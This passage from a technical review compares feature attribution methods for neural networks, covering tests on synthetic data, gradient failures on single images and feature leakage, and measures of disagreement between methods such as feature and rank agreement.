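The methods differed more clearly on the study's artificial data. On three tasks with 20 features each, the rank correlation with the intended attributions was 0.52 to 0.71 for the new method and 0.40 to 0.52 for gradient × input. Integrated gradients did only slightly better than gradient × input. But the intended attributions came from the true score of one class, while the labels depend only on the differences between class scores. Adding the same function to every true score would change the intended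 attributions without changing any data, so no method could recover them reliably.

### Failures on single images

A ranking for a whole dataset can be correct even if the gradients are misleading for every single sample. *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* shows how this can happen, although its 2021 experiments concern single images. In a modified version of the retraining test, the paper trained one network on only the pixels with the highest gradients and another on the same number of pixels with the lowest gradients. If gradients mark useful pixels, the first network should be more accurate.

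This was true for house numbers. For pictures of clothing, gradients did no better than a random ranking at most levels. For two sets of photographs, the network trained on the lowest-ranked pixels was more accurate whenever fewer than 40 percent of the pixels were kept. Adversarially trained networks, which learn from images altered to mislead them, gave much better results. Since each image has its own pattern of missing pixels, clues from the gaps may have affected these figures too.

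The paper's next experiment avoids retraining because it uses images in which the informative part is already known. Each image has two blocks, one above the other in random order. One contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the class, and the other contains a fixed pattern with no information. The networks were 99.99 percent accurate, and blanking the uninformative block hardly ever changed a prediction, but the gradients highlighted both blocks.

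The gradients for one image also highlight places where the digit appears in other images, which the paper calls feature leakage. When the digit was always in the top block, the gradients highlighted only that block.

A simplified version shows the effect on the average. Each sample has ten numbers. The label, 1 or −1, appears in one of the first five, chosen at random, and the other nine numbers are zero. For very wide networks with one hidden layer, the paper proves that training can lead to a solution whose gradients are equally large for the first five numbers and zero for the last five. An experiment with 10,000 hidden units gave the same pattern.

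This ranking is wrong for a single sample, because only one of the five positions contains the label, but it is exactly right when averaged over the dataset. All five positions are then equally useful and tie for first place, while the five useless ones score zero. The experiments are therefore strong evidence against using plain gradients to explain individual images, but not against using them to rank the columns of a table.

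### Disagreement between methods

Researchers can measure how much two methods disagree even when no correct answer is available. Krishna and colleagues did this in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), and *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) describes their main measures. Feature agreement is the overlap between two top-k lists, and rank agreement also requires each shared feature to be at the same rank in both lists. Sign agreement measures whether the features have the same direction of effect, so it doesn't apply after taking absolute values.

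For example, one method might rank a lender's top features as age, income, debt, rent, savings, while another ranks them as income, age, debt, savings, tenure. The lists share four of their five features, so feature agreement is 80 percent. Only debt has the same position in both, so rank agreement is 20 percent.

Krishna and colleagues compared six methods on four benchmarks. Sarpong and Commey summarise the result as median rank correlations below 0.5 between methods that people widely treat as interchangeable. But they argue that most such comparisons are little use for finding errors, because the methods measure different things. In the power-plant model, for example, the rankings by average absolute gradient and by total effect index have a rank correlation of −0.5, although both calculations are exact.

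Before treating disagreement between two methods as a fault, Sarpong and Commey recommend checking that both explain the same output for the same features, treat absent features the same way, and use matching baselines and sampling. A method that gives different orders when repeated with identical settings is itself unstable. *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024) also treats the choice of baseline as a source of misinterpretation, and uses simulations to examine whether averaged ranks can measure importance for a whole model.

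Which methods agree also depends on the data. On text, *Dynamic Top-k Estimation Consolidates Disagreement between Feature Attribution Methods* (2023) found the least agreement in pairs that included integrated gradients or gradient × input. The highest agreement was between LIME and a Shapley method, both of which alter the input and observe the output. Krishna and colleagues had found the opposite, with gradient methods agreeing more. For pairs that agreed poorly on short lists, agreement rose as the lists got longer, but some of that rise would occur even with random rankings. In a 20-word sentence, two random rankings share on average a quarter of their top five words and half of their top ten.

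Most of these comparisons used one network or very few. The order of collinear features can change with retraining, so a comparison of two methods on one network may be atypical. *An Empirical Evaluation of the Rashomon Effect in Explainable Machine Learning* (2023) extended the comparisons to many equally good models and, for each model, ranked the pairs of methods by how much they disagreed.

High agreement between methods isn't evidence of accuracy, since they can share an error. In the height study, integrated gradients, DeepLIFT and Gradient SHAP had almost identical precision and recall, but all three missed most of the dominant variants that plain gradients found, so a majority vote among the four methods would have favoured the worse ranking.
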